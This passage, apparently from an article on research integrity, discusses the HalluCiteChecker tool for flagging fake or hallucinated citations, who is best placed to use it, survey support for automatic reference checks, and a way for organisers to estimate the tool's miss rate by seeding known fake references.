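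*HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a tool meant for authors to use before submission, as well as for reviewers and organisers. Authors are best placed to resolve false flags, because they should already have the cited paper and can check it in seconds. Checking early also lets them correct a bad reference before it leads to an accusation.

Researchers seem to welcome automatic checks. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 70% strongly supported checking references automatically at submission, and only 3% opposed it. Fewer might support it after having to defend a reference that was wrongly flagged.

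Neither conference's account includes a miss rate. Organisers could estimate one by adding known fakes, including real titles with the wrong authors, to a sample of reference lists. They could then count how many of the fakes the software flags and how many of those the reviewers confirm.
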